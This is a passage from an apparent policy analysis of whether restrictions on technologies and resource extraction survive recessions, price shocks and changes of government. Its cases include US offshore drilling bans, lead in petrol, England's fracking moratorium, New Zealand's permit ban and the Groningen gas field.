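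In *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, Jordan and Moore ask whether politicians can deliberately make policies durable. They separate a policy's goals from its instruments and its results, because each can last while the others change. They also examine the idea that effective policies lock in some elements and leave others open to revision. The European Union's climate policy, for example, has fixed long-term targets, but review clauses require specific rules to be re-evaluated on set dates. Jordan and Moore call this combination "active durability", meaning that the policy package can still reach its goals when its parts change. They think it would be a mistake to lock in everything and hand control to independent agencies, because rules that nobody can revise become outdated as science and technology advance. The EU's rules on emissions trading, car emissions and biofuels have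 changed almost constantly since 1990, and Jordan and Moore acknowledge that some of those changes reduced investors' confidence.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the salience mechanism. A review clause puts a restriction back on the agenda on a date that opponents can prepare for and that may fall during a crisis. Without reviews, though, drift can make a restriction on a fast-moving technology ineffective. One solution is to let officials update technical definitions routinely but set no review date for the prohibition itself, so that each revision draws too little interest to prompt a campaign.

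### Technologies that were never built

All this evidence concerns laws that were passed and recorded. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology, because restraint leaves so little evidence. A cancelled project may leave only a few files, which the government may keep secret, and an idea that scientists chose not to pursue may leave no record.

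Sweden's atomic bomb programme is a forgotten case of a country giving up a technology. Swedish scientists worked towards a weapon from the 1940s, and by the 1960s the country had the reactors and expertise to make one realistic. The government abandoned the programme and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Correcting the count weakens the claim that technologies always spread, but it doesn't show that restraint survives crises. Sweden had American protection in practice, and the bomb would have been expensive, so it gave up less than "technological restraint" suggests. Many other projects ended because they cost too much or because something else did the job better, and a recession would have strengthened those reasons. The relevant cases are those where a government kept refusing a technology that had become cheap, useful and urgently wanted, and there are surely fewer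 of them.

Maas argues that restraint has been more common than people assume, but he doesn't conclude that a halt on AI would be feasible or wise. A country that gives up nuclear weapons forgoes one weapon with one customer, its government, while AI has many developers and uses in almost every industry.

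## Do recessions loosen rules, or do new governments?

There are two explanations for why restrictions often loosen in hard times. Hardship itself may lead almost any government to loosen rules once unemployment or prices rise far enough. Or a party that already disliked a rule may win office, drop the rule and cite the hardship as its reason. Supporters of a restriction should watch the economy if hardship is the cause, and elections if a change of government is. In the second case, a restriction that all the main parties accept could survive a severe slump.

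The effects of recessions and new governments are hard to tell apart because recessions also bring down governments. The party in the White House lost the presidential elections of 1932, 1980 and 2008, all recession years.

### Public opinion in a downturn

If economic hardship loosens rules regardless of who is in power, it probably does so partly by changing what voters want. Researchers could test this using the recession that began in late 2007. In Pew polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence that the Earth was warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009.

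The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen compared US states during the recession. Where unemployment rose, people searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In surveys, they were also less likely to believe that global warming was happening or to support action against it. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found a similar link in American and European polls. They argued that concern fell too suddenly for partisan conflict, press coverage or the weather to explain the drop.

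Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* notes that in Kahn and Kotchen's survey data, unemployed Americans were as likely as employed ones to believe in warming and to support action against it. Unemployment was linked to these views only in comparisons between states. If losing a job doesn't change people's views, something else about high-unemployment states must have changed them, perhaps what local politicians said and newspapers printed.

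*Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection* (Kenny, 2019) makes the widest comparison, using World Values Survey data from before the recession (2004 to 2007) and after it (2010 to 2014). Respondents chose between protecting the environment, even if that meant losing some growth and jobs, and putting growth and jobs first. Support for putting the environment first fell by 28 percentage points in Spain and 16 in the United States. In Germany, where unemployment fell, it rose by 13. In Kenny's model, someone with average characteristics has a 62% chance of choosing the environment when unemployment is 3.5%, and a 45% chance when it is 12.5%.

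Changes in economic growth and in income per head had no significant effect once Kenny accounted for unemployment. The result held when he dropped each country in turn, including Spain. But the estimate depends on changes in 20 countries between two surveys, and Kenny says it can't show the mechanism. Unemployment might make people feel insecure, or just push the environment out of the news.

Studies that interview the same people twice can better separate the effects of recessions from those of politics, and they disagree. Kenny cites a study by Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz that followed about a thousand Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found no sign that personal or local hardship lowered the priority people gave to global warming. Support fell instead where members of Congress had cast anti-environment votes, according to E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession.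 Will it again?* John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, had a climate policy, but a year later leading Republicans were calling climate science a hoax.

Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, also followed a panel of Americans and found a large effect. Among people in the labour force, a one-point rise in local unemployment cut the probability of believing that climate change is real and requires action by three to five points. US unemployment rose by about five points in the recession, and about two thirds of adults were in the labour force. Applied to the whole country, Meyer's estimate implies a fall of 10 to 17 points, enough to explain most or all of the drop in the Pew polls. That would mean politicians had little influence, so the true effect is probably at the low end of that range or below it.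 An effect of zero also looks unlikely, because Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny climate change, and cues from Republican politicians can't easily explain a change among Democrats.

Later crises moved opinion much less. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a lockdown. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Attention did fall, with the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate dropping by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. However, the lockdown had barely raised unemployment, because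 the British government was paying the wages of millions of idle workers.

In April 2022, Rinscheid and Koos (2023, *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*) tested the effect of a price shock by asking 5,438 Germans to imagine the coming autumn. Some pictured Russia stopping all deliveries of raw materials and the price of gas, electricity and food rising drastically, while others pictured the war over and the pandemic mostly contained. The two groups were about equally willing to pay more to limit climate change. The experiment probably understates the effect of a real shock, since imagining higher bills is easier than paying them. Fuel prices had also already risen by about a quarter since January, so the crisis was affecting the comparison group too.

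American polls over four decades are consistent with economic downturns weakening support for environmental protection temporarily. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low* reports that Americans have put the environment ahead of economic growth in most years since 1984, except from 2009 to 2013. Support for the environment over energy production also weakens when energy prices are high. In March 2026, in the first weeks of the Gulf war, 58% still chose the environment over growth and 57% chose it over energy production.

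Mass unemployment probably lowers support for a costly protection enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority for a few years. The evidence that a price shock does the same is weaker. Nearly all of it concerns climate change, a slow problem that many voters already doubted. Views on a nearby nuclear reactor may be firmer.

### What governments did in hard times

The United States tightened its transport rules during one slump and loosened them during another. In the Depression, railways and established hauliers complained of ruinous competition, and Congress brought trucking under federal control in 1935 and airlines in 1938. Officials decided which companies could serve a route and approved their prices. During the stagflation of the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high, the same rules looked like one reason prices were high. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978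 and most of trucking and the railways in 1980.

A change of party doesn't explain this. Gerald Ford, a Republican, started the campaign, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed all three of those laws. Edward Kennedy, a prominent liberal, was one of the campaign's leaders in the Senate, even though Democrats had written the rules in the 1930s. Hardship isn't a full explanation either, because economists had attacked the rules for years before inflation took off and gave politicians a reason to listen.

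Energy rules followed a similar course. Richard Nixon froze prices across the economy in 1971, and Congress kept the controls on oil after the Arab embargo of 1973. Jimmy Carter began to phase them out in 1979, before the change of government. Ronald Reagan mainly sped up the process by ending them in January 1981, eight months before they were due to expire.

Stagflation ended controls on prices and competition, but at most delayed environmental and safety rules that protected health. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeatedly postponed limits on car exhaust that were due in 1975, but kept the goal. Congress also passed laws on toxic chemicals in 1976 and hazardous waste cleanup in 1980.

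### Lead in petrol

In the early 1980s, US limits on lead in petrol faced both a new government hostile to regulation and what was then the country's worst recession since the 1930s. The EPA had been reducing lead in petrol since the 1970s because lead damages children's brains. When Reagan took office in 1981, he set up a task force on regulatory relief under Vice President George Bush, which chose the lead limits for review. In February 1982 the EPA proposed looser rules for small refineries and invited comments on relaxing the limits for everyone. Its head, Anne Gorsuch, had already hinted to one small refiner that the agency would not enforce the existing limits.

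In October 1982 the same administration tightened the limits instead, when unemployment was above 10% and within two months of its peak. Three years later the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%, to 0.1 grams a gallon, starting in January 1986.

A national health survey had changed the argument by showing that the average American's blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Voters usually can't see the harm a restriction prevents, but here a blood test could measure it. Large refiners had also invested in making unleaded petrol and did not want smaller competitors to have an exemption. The EPA let refineries trade lead allowances, which made the limits cheaper to meet. Neither the recession nor the new government was enough to loosen a rule with visible benefits and some industry support.

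### Financial rules after 2008

Governments added financial rules after 2008, while unemployment was high. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened supervision of large banks, restricted their trading on their own account and created a consumer protection agency. That year, regulators from the main economies also agreed that banks must hold more capital.

A change of government could explain Dodd-Frank, since Democrats had won the presidency in 2008 and nearly all Republicans voted against the bill. But it can't explain the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which imposed strict new accounting duties on companies after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Congress passed it in July 2002, under a Republican president and shortly after a recession, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

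Financial rules have multiplied in hard times and weakened in prosperous ones. In May 2018, with unemployment below 4%, a Republican Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, with some Democratic votes. The main barriers between commercial and investment banking, which dated from 1933, lasted until Congress repealed them during the boom of 1999. The evidence from finance alone would suggest that booms weaken restrictions in general.

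### Waivers in the pandemic

In May 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to waive or rescind rules that might hold back the economic recovery, and to consider which temporary waivers should become permanent. The health department alone later listed about 380 changes it had made in response to the pandemic. Some waivers across the government became permanent and others did not, but there seems to be no complete count.

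In March 2020 the EPA announced that it would generally not seek penalties for missed pollution monitoring if the pandemic was the cause, and it ended that policy on 31 August. More than 30 states let bars and restaurants sell takeaway cocktails, which very few had allowed before, and over 20 have since made this permanent. Restaurants and their customers noticed the benefit and could defend it, while the EPA's policy had no comparable group of supporters, although it saved factories money.

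President Biden revoked Trump's order in February 2021, when unemployment was still above 6%. The change of government therefore ended a deregulation drive before the hardship was over.

### Environmental rules in Europe

European Union (EU) environmental policy partly separates the effects of a recession from those of a new government, because José Manuel Barroso led the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, from late 2004 until 2014. Burns, Eckersley and Tobin (2020), in *EU environmental policy in times of crisis*, scored the ambition of all 68 environmental proposals that the EU adopted over nearly the same period and interviewed 46 people involved. They found that the crisis was one of several influences. The others included a preference for deregulation, growing differences between member states after the EU expanded eastwards, and existing EU laws on most environmental problems,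 which would have slowed new legislation even in a boom.

Work on policy dismantling, the cutting or weakening of existing measures, is less reassuring about the Commission. Steinebach and Knill, in *Brakeman rather than Entrepreneur*, argue that it went from promoting environmental rules to restraining them. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, studied the detailed measures the Commission writes to put laws into effect, using the EU's ecolabel for greener products and its ecodesign rules on energy use as cases. They link changes hidden in those measures to the priority the Commission gave to growth after the crisis. A count of repealed laws would miss this weakening.

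Yet the EU passed what was then its largest package of climate laws in December 2008, three months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Policy changed more sharply after Jean-Claude Juncker replaced Barroso in November 2014. Within weeks, with the economy recovering, the new Commission announced it would withdraw a proposal on recycling, though it later produced a replacement. Recession seems to have made the EU more cautious about new rules without causing it to abandon many old ones. More recently, the EU delayed duties under its AI law to help competitiveness, even though it was not in a recession.

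### Citing a crisis

The clearest recent example of turnover comes from the United States. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, though the country was producing more oil than ever. The Gulf war caused real shortages more than a year later. Trump used executive powers to support oil and coal, but they can't make up for the supplies lost in the war, according to Bittle (2026), in *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency.'*

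In 2025 the Department of Energy ordered an ageing coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its planned retirement. A federal court ruled in September 2026 that the department had overstepped its powers (The Energy Mix, *A U.S. Federal Judge Told Trump There's No 'Emergency'*, 2026). A government can easily claim an emergency, but courts may check whether one exists.

In the same month, the EPA finalised a partial repeal of the Biden administration's 2024 limits on carbon pollution, and opponents sued within three days (Rowe 2026, *Environmental agencies sue over EPA pollution rule roll back*). In *Trump's 'largest deregulatory action ever' in the power sector*, Blum (2026) connects the repeal to data centres' demand for electricity. The EPA had proposed the repeal in June 2025, well before the war, so the oil shock can't have been the original reason.

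### Blame and scarcity

These cases suggest that whether governments add or remove rules in a crisis depends on what politicians and voters blame for it. When they blame too little regulation, governments add rules, as they did after the accounting frauds and the bank failures. When they blame scarcity, governments remove rules that seem to keep supply down and prices up, as in the 1970s. A restriction that nobody connects with the crisis mostly stays as it was.

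Shortages also lead governments to make new rules limiting consumption. After the 1973 embargo, Congress introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where states had previously set their own, and later set fuel economy standards for cars. It also barred most further environmental lawsuits against an oil pipeline across Alaska, clearing the way for the project. In 2022, European governments limited the heating of public buildings while they looked for more gas. Shortages therefore pose the greatest threat to limits on production, such as bans on drilling and on running reactors.

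The pattern could easily become circular, because someone who knows that a government removed a rule may assume that people blamed the crisis on scarcity. A fair test would record what newspapers and official inquiries blamed in the first few months, before anyone knew what would happen to the rules. Politicians also fight over what to blame. In 2008 some Republicans blamed government housing policy for the bank failures, and if they had won that argument, the new financial rules might have been much weaker.

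### How to separate a crisis from a change of government

Comparing years with and without a change of government would understate the effect of a crisis, because crises cause some of those changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a party friendly to a restriction repeals it in 1% of normal years and 2% of crisis years, while a hostile party repeals it in 5% and 10%. Suppose also that hostile parties govern in 30% of normal years but 60% of crisis years, because voters punish whoever is in charge. The overall chance of repeal is then 2.2% in a normal year and 6.8% in a crisis year. If hostile parties still governed only 30% of the time, the crisis figure would be 4.4%. Of the 4.6-point increase, hardship therefore causes 2.2 points directly, and the extra turnover, which the crisis also caused, adds the other 2.4.

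The best evidence that economic hardship loosens rules comes from repeals by a party that had supported the restriction, since a change of government can't explain them. American transport deregulation is one such case. Taiwan's return to nuclear power also came under the party that had written the phase-out, but Belgium's followed a change of coalition. If hostile parties repealed restrictions about as often in booms as in slumps, that would be evidence that new governments were the cause. The date a repeal was first drafted also matters, because a crisis probably isn't needed to explain a repeal that a party had already promised.

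Fixed election dates would help separate the effects of hardship and turnover. US states elect governors on a set calendar, so when a national recession arrives, some states are about to vote and others must wait three years. Hardship is the likelier cause if rules loosen equally fast in both groups, and turnover is likelier if they loosen mainly after elections. However, an election may also change the votes of politicians who keep their seats. Some members of the old Congress switched to supporting the repeal of Prohibition in December 1932, after the election but before the new Congress took office. A researcher who looked only at who held the seats would count those switches as evidence for hardship.

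Nobody seems to have tested this on technology restrictions. A good start would be to add each state's yearly unemployment rate and governing party to Freitas-Groff's histories of more than 800 state policies. Most of those policies have nothing to do with technology, but the results would at least show whether repeals cluster in recessions, after elections, or only when the two coincide.

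## Drilling bans: does the legal form protect them?

Since the early 1980s the United States has restricted offshore drilling through yearly funding riders, presidential orders, a statute with an end date and an emergency suspension. These restrictions covered neighbouring waters, and some were in force in the same month, at the same oil price, so they are a good test of whether a ban's legal form affects its chances of surviving a crisis.

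If Congress does nothing, a ban in an ordinary statute with no end date stays in force, while a ban in a funding rider lapses because Congress must pass the rider again each year.

### Two layers of ban

The federal government controls the seabed from about three to about 200 nautical miles offshore and auctions leases on it to oil companies. In 1981 James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, proposed offering almost all of it for lease. Congress responded with a clause in the Interior Department's spending law for 1982 that barred the department from spending money on leasing in some waters off California.

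Members of Congress from other coasts soon asked for the same protection. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2011) lists the riders year by year. From 1989 they covered parts of the Pacific, the Atlantic, the Gulf of Mexico and Alaska. The riders closed 54 million acres in 1984, 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and 84 million in 1990. Oil was cheap from 1986 to 1988, so high prices can't explain why the closed area was smallest then.

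In June 1990 President George H. W. Bush added a second ban, a directive that closed most of the same waters to leasing until 2000. President Clinton later extended it to 2012. The Interior Department could not lease those waters while either ban was in force.

Congress renewed the riders 26 times, through two recessions, the price shock that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Hurricane Katrina, which shut down most oil production in the Gulf of Mexico in 2005. A ban that lapses unless Congress renews it is less fragile than it sounds, because the rider is part of a spending law that the government needs. A president who vetoed the law to remove the rider would have left the Interior Department without money.

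The yearly vote did make it easy to bargain over which areas the ban covered. In 2003 Congress dropped the North Aleutian Basin from the rider because Alaska's delegation asked it to. Companies couldn't plan around a map that changed each year, and some leaseholders sued to make the government buy back leases they could not use.

### Four-dollar petrol

The average American price of petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008 and peaked at $4.11 in July. John McCain, then running for president, dropped his support for the federal ban in June. On 14 July President George W. Bush lifted the directive his father had issued. This had no immediate legal effect because the riders were still in force, but it left Congress as the only obstacle to drilling.

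Democrats controlled both chambers, and their leaders in the House refused for months to allow a vote on drilling. Republicans stayed in the House chamber during the August recess to make speeches about it. On 16 September the House passed a Democratic compromise to open waters more than 100 miles from shore, or more than 50 miles if the neighbouring state agreed, but the Senate did not pass it.

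Congress needed a stopgap to keep the government open when the spending laws ran out on 30 September, and Bush threatened to veto any that contained the rider. Lehman Brothers had failed two weeks before that deadline, and the election was five weeks after it. Democrats left the rider out. Hagerty (2010), in an earlier edition of *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, writes that the main aim of dropping it was to raise domestic output at a time of volatile oil prices and an exceptionally weak economy.

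If Congress had written the same ban into an ordinary statute in 1982, the ban would probably have survived 2008, given the same politicians and petrol price. Bush couldn't have ended it by threatening a veto, because a veto only stops new laws. He would have needed both chambers to pass a repeal, and the Senate had not passed even the compromise. But the price shock had just led Democrats who had defended the riders for years to vote to open part of the closed area, so Congress might have narrowed a permanent ban the following year.

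Once the rider was gone, its supporters had to win a vote to get it back. They had an excellent opportunity in March 2009, when Congress passed a spending law for the rest of the fiscal year. Barack Obama was president, Democrats had larger majorities, and petrol cost less than $2 a gallon, but the law contained no rider. Low prices had removed both the case for drilling and the urgency of stopping it, so the lapse outlasted the price shock that caused it.

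In 2006 Congress passed a statute that closed most waters in the eastern Gulf of Mexico within 125 miles of Florida to leasing until June 2022. That ban stayed in force when the riders lapsed in September 2008, even though companies wanted the eastern Gulf more than most of the Atlantic because it borders one of the richest oil regions in the world. The comparison suggests that the ban survived because Congress did not have to renew it.

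This case doesn't isolate the effect of legal form, because the 2006 statute was also a bargain. Hagerty notes that it opened 5.8 million acres that had been off limits. It also gave Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas a share of the royalties from new leases, so senators from those states had reasons to leave it alone that were unrelated to its legal form.

### Reopened waters, few leases

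Almost no drilling followed the end of both layers of the ban. Hagerty reports that by May 2011 the government had held no lease sales in the reopened areas. It had planned a sale off Virginia before the ban ended, but then took it off the schedule. The last federal lease sales were in 1983 off the Atlantic coast and in 1984 off California.

New leases would have come too late to lower the prices of 2008. In 2007 the Energy Information Administration forecast that leasing in the closed waters could not begin before 2012 or production before 2017, with no significant effect on prices before 2030. The Interior Department has to include each sale in a five-year programme, which takes years to write and gives governors and the public several chances to object. That procedure stayed in place when the bans ended, so nobody could drill there unless officials scheduled a sale.

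So the moratoria survived in practice after they lapsed legally. It is hard to say whether they would have survived so long without an accident. On 31 March 2010 Obama announced plans to explore for oil off the mid and south Atlantic coasts and in more of the eastern Gulf. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. On 1 December the administration dropped those waters from its plans.

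### The pause after Deepwater Horizon

In late May 2010 the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months and stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. National unemployment was above 9%, and Louisiana politicians from both parties objected that the state was losing jobs as well as its fishing season. Companies that served the rigs sued. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the suspension, finding that the department had not justified such a broad measure.

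The department replaced it on 12 July with a new order due to run until 30 November, but lifted that order on 12 October after issuing new safety rules. In September a group of federal agencies had estimated that the pause temporarily reduced Gulf coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, well below some of the forecasts made when it began.

Ending the suspension early made little difference to drilling. Companies had to show that they could contain a blowout to get a permit, and the department did not approve the first new deepwater well of the kind it had halted until 28 February 2011. Critics called this second delay a "permitorium". The suspension had a near end date and was easy to shorten, but the safety rules that replaced it had no end date and slowed drilling for longer.

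### Orders that one president signs and another cancels

Presidents can close unleased parts of the seabed under section 12(a) of the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the 1953 law that governs offshore leasing. The section has no clause on whether a later president may reopen them. In December 2016, weeks before leaving office, President Obama used it to close most of the American Arctic Ocean with no end date. President Trump cancelled the withdrawal in April 2017. In 2019 Sharon Gleason, a federal judge in Alaska, ruled that only Congress could cancel it. President Biden restored the withdrawal in 2021, before an appeals court had decided the case. The court then threw out Gleason's ruling because there was nothing left to dispute.

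If Gleason's reading had stood, section 12(a) would have allowed very durable bans, which a president could impose alone and only a majority of both chambers could undo. Biden tried to use it on 6 January 2025, withdrawing 625 million acres, including the whole Atlantic and Pacific coasts of the mainland and the eastern Gulf. Trump revoked the order two weeks later, on his first day back in office.

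The courts still haven't decided whether Trump could revoke Biden's withdrawals. In October 2025 a federal judge in Louisiana ruled that Biden had exceeded his authority by making them. In August 2026 Judge Gleason dismissed a challenge to Trump's revocation because the environmental groups behind it could not yet show imminent harm (Farah 2026, *Trump's offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge*). The judge could only speculate about whether a future lease sale would include the disputed waters. The groups say they will return to court when drilling is closer.

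Trump has also used this power to prevent drilling. In September 2020, two months before an election in which he needed Florida, he closed the eastern Gulf and the waters off Florida's Atlantic coast, Georgia and South Carolina to new leasing from July 2022 until the end of June 2032. The statutory ban in the eastern Gulf expired on 30 June 2022, the month American petrol first reached $5 a gallon. If nothing had replaced it, drilling companies could have asked for leases there at the height of a price shock. Trump's order took effect on 1 July, so supporters of the ban didn't have to win an extension.

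### Leasing during the Hormuz crisis

The current push for offshore drilling began before the war in the Gulf. Trump ordered it in January 2025, and the Interior Department started work on a new five-year programme that April. A draft in November 2025 proposed 34 lease sales: 21 off Alaska, seven in the Gulf of Mexico and six off California. The programme was still a proposal in November 2026. According to Oceana's campaign page *Protect Our Coasts*, it covers the entire coasts of California and Alaska and large areas off Florida's Gulf coast, but leaves out the Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest.

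Congress has meanwhile made lease sales the default in the parts of the Gulf that were already open. A 2025 tax and spending law requires 30 of them by 2040. The first, in December 2025, raised $279.4 million in high bids. The second, in March 2026, was the first since the war began and raised only about $47 million, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). The August sale raised $82.7 million, apparently making it the second-weakest Gulf auction since at least 2013, after the one in March (Bikales 2026, *Interior raises $82.7M in Gulf oil and gas lease sale*).

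Sixteen companies bid in August on about 0.4% of the 81 million acres on offer, according to MarineLink's *Gulf of Mexico Lease Sale Attracts $82.7 Million in High Bids* (2026). Oil prices had reached four-year highs by then, but a company that wins a lease today will probably not produce from it for several years, so it cares more about prices in the 2030s than prices this autumn. Onshore shale wells cost less to start and pay back sooner. The guaranteed schedule may also have weakened bidding, since a company that skips one auction can bid in another about six months later.

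Environmental groups have sued over all three sales. In their latest suit, filed on 17 November, they argue that the government held the August auction without the legally required environmental review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Alaska's Cook Inlet Set for Fresh Offshore Lease Sale* (2026) reports that the department wants to hold a sale in Cook Inlet, Alaska, early in 2027. A sale there in December 2022 attracted one bid.

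High prices have not persuaded the coastal states to accept offshore drilling. In California, Representative Jimmy Panetta and local officials met at the Monterey Bay Aquarium on 10 August to restate their opposition (Monterey County NOW's *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas*). On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to strengthen the state's protections against offshore drilling (SEJ's *Can California Stop Trump From Drilling Off Its Coast?* (2026)).

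California can make drilling difficult even in waters it doesn't control. Oil from a federal lease usually comes ashore by pipeline, and in 2018 the state barred its agencies from leasing the nearshore seabed for new pipelines serving new federal drilling. Federal law also lets a state with an approved coastal programme object to projects that conflict with it. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump administration ratchets up its fight to get more oil flowing* (2026), the Trump administration is now reviewing California's programme as part of its effort to get more oil flowing through the state, and environmental groups fear that California could lose its power to object. Abramsky argues in *Trump's "Drill, Baby, Drill" Regime Is Now Targeting California's Coastline* (2026) that the administration has already decided on that result, and that an earlier federal review had asked for only two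 minor improvements.

Florida's opposition is harder to explain by party. In 2018 its voters put a ban on drilling in state waters into the state constitution, and Rick Scott, then governor, persuaded the first Trump administration to exempt Florida from a drilling plan. On 2 October 2026 Scott and Ashley Moody, now the state's Republican senators, introduced a bill to protect military training in the Gulf, and campaigners want to build on it to remove the whole coast from the leasing programme. *Council gives support of opposition to expand offshore oil and gas drilling* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that in early November the council of Sanibel, an island resort, backed a letter with the same demand, which 54 state and local officials had already signed.

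Oceana counts almost 400,000 public comments on the programme, nearly all of them against expansion. Campaigns organise such comments, so they are weak evidence of what the average voter thinks. Republican senators' opposition to their own president on drilling during an oil shock is stronger evidence, because the senators presumably know what Florida's hotel owners and retired voters will accept.

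### New Zealand's permit ban

In April 2018 New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the government would issue no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. Parliament put this into law that November. Companies kept their existing permits and could still apply for new onshore ones in Taranaki, the region where the country produces its gas.

New Zealand's ban stayed in force by default, but it was easy to repeal. The country has a single chamber of parliament and its courts cannot strike down statutes, so any government with a majority can change almost any law. The ban survived the energy crisis of 2022, when Ardern's Labour Party held a majority by itself. In October 2023 Labour lost power to three parties that opposed the ban. They repealed it on 31 July 2025 by 68 votes to 54.

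A shortage came between the election and the repeal. Gas production was falling faster than forecast, and in August 2024, when low lakes also cut hydroelectric output, wholesale electricity passed 800 New Zealand dollars per MWh on some days and some factories closed. The government repeatedly cited the shortage, but it had announced the repeal in June, two months before the worst of it. The ban had also done little to cause the shortage, because a field that a company started looking for in 2018 would probably not have been producing by 2024.

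The change of government is therefore the better explanation for the repeal, though hardship may have changed the position of one of the three governing parties. New Zealand First voted for the ban in 2018 as Labour's partner, but Shane Jones, its resources minister, led the repeal. In 2025 the government set aside 200 million New Zealand dollars to invest in new gas fields alongside private companies, which suggests it did not expect repeal alone to bring the companies back.

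### England's fracking moratorium

Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. In August 2019 the company Cuadrilla set off a magnitude 2.9 earthquake at its site near Blackpool, which was strong enough to shake houses. That November, with an election weeks away, the Conservative government announced that it would grant no further consents for fracking in England. This moratorium was only a statement of policy. It had no end date, so it stayed in force by default, but one minister could withdraw it.

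Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022, days after European gas prices hit their record. On 22 September her government lifted the moratorium on fracking. A British Geological Survey report published the same day found that scientists still could not reliably predict earthquakes caused by fracking. Many Conservative MPs with shale gas in their constituencies objected. Their party had promised in its 2019 manifesto not to support fracking unless science showed it was safe.

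On 19 October Labour forced a vote on banning fracking. Government whips told Conservative MPs to treat it as a vote of confidence, but a minister then told the Commons that it wasn't one. MPs accused each other of manhandling colleagues in the lobby. The government won the vote, but Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within a week. Nobody had fracked a well in the 35 days it was lifted.

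The restriction was easy to lift and to restore because its legal form let a single minister change it. If Truss had repealed a statute, Sunak would have needed a new one, and his divided party might well have preferred not to pursue it.

The ban was also easier to restore because MPs who voted to keep it were giving up very little gas. England's shale is full of faults, and the country's towns are close together. Kwasi Kwarteng, who was chancellor when the moratorium ended, had written in March that fracking would take up to a decade to produce enough gas to matter. Chris Cornelius, a founder of Cuadrilla, said in September that he did not expect fracking to work at scale in Britain.

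Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to ban fracking permanently. In October 2025 Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, said the government would put the ban into law. Reform UK, then leading national polls, wanted to start drilling. A Reform government with a majority could still repeal a statute, but it would need a vote in Parliament. At the end of 2025 the restriction was still a ministerial policy.

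### Groningen

The Groningen field in the north of the Netherlands is one of the largest gas fields in Europe. Production began in 1963 and earned the Dutch state about 363 billion euros. Extracting the gas compacted the porous rock that held it, which caused earthquakes from 1991. They were shallow, so even moderate ones cracked walls. The strongest, near the village of Huizinge in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. The government nevertheless let production rise to about 54 billion cubic metres in 2013.

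After another strong earthquake in January 2018, the government decided to end production by 2030, and later brought the date forward. A law passed in 2018 required the minister to set a production level every year, no higher than the country needed for security of supply. So when the gas crisis began, the restriction depended on one minister's yearly decision, and he could cite security of supply as an obvious argument for pumping more.

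Refusing to produce more gas from Groningen was expensive. A billion cubic metres of Groningen gas contains almost 10 million MWh of energy, so it was worth about 1.2 billion euros at the average European price for 2022 of 120 euros per MWh. In 2018 the Dutch mining regulator had advised cutting production to 12 billion cubic metres a year for safety. The field produced about 4.5 billion in the year to October 2022. The extra 7.5 billion from returning to the 2018 limit would have been worth nearly 9 billion euros, although the added supply would have lowered the price a little. A price shock should put the most pressure on a ban when the wells are ready to use, as these were.

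Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, urged the Dutch to reconsider. The government kept the field available only as a last resort, in case homes and hospitals ran out of gas. That October it cut planned production again, to 2.8 billion cubic metres. Regular production stopped on 1 October 2023.

In February 2023 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state and the owners of the Groningen gas field, Shell and ExxonMobil, had for decades put gas revenue ahead of residents' safety. Residents had reported damage to tens of thousands of buildings, and many had spent years arguing with officials over compensation. The government apologised publicly and promised 22 billion euros over 30 years for repairs, stronger houses and the regional economy. Reopening the field after that would have meant going back on the apology.

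The closure became permanent by law only in April 2024, when gas prices were back below 30 euros. Even then, the Senate postponed its vote because some members worried about security of supply, and the responsible minister, Hans Vijlbrief, threatened to resign. The Senate passed the law on 16 April, and it took effect three days later. The operator has since had to seal the wells, which makes restarting production slower and more expensive, just as dismantling a reactor does.

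### What the default explains

| Restriction | Who could end it | If nobody acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding riders | House, Senate or president, by blocking renewal | It ended within a year | Lapsed in 2008 |
| US presidential withdrawals | A later president, though courts have not settled this | It stayed until any end date | Lifted in 2008, revoked in 2017 and 2025 |
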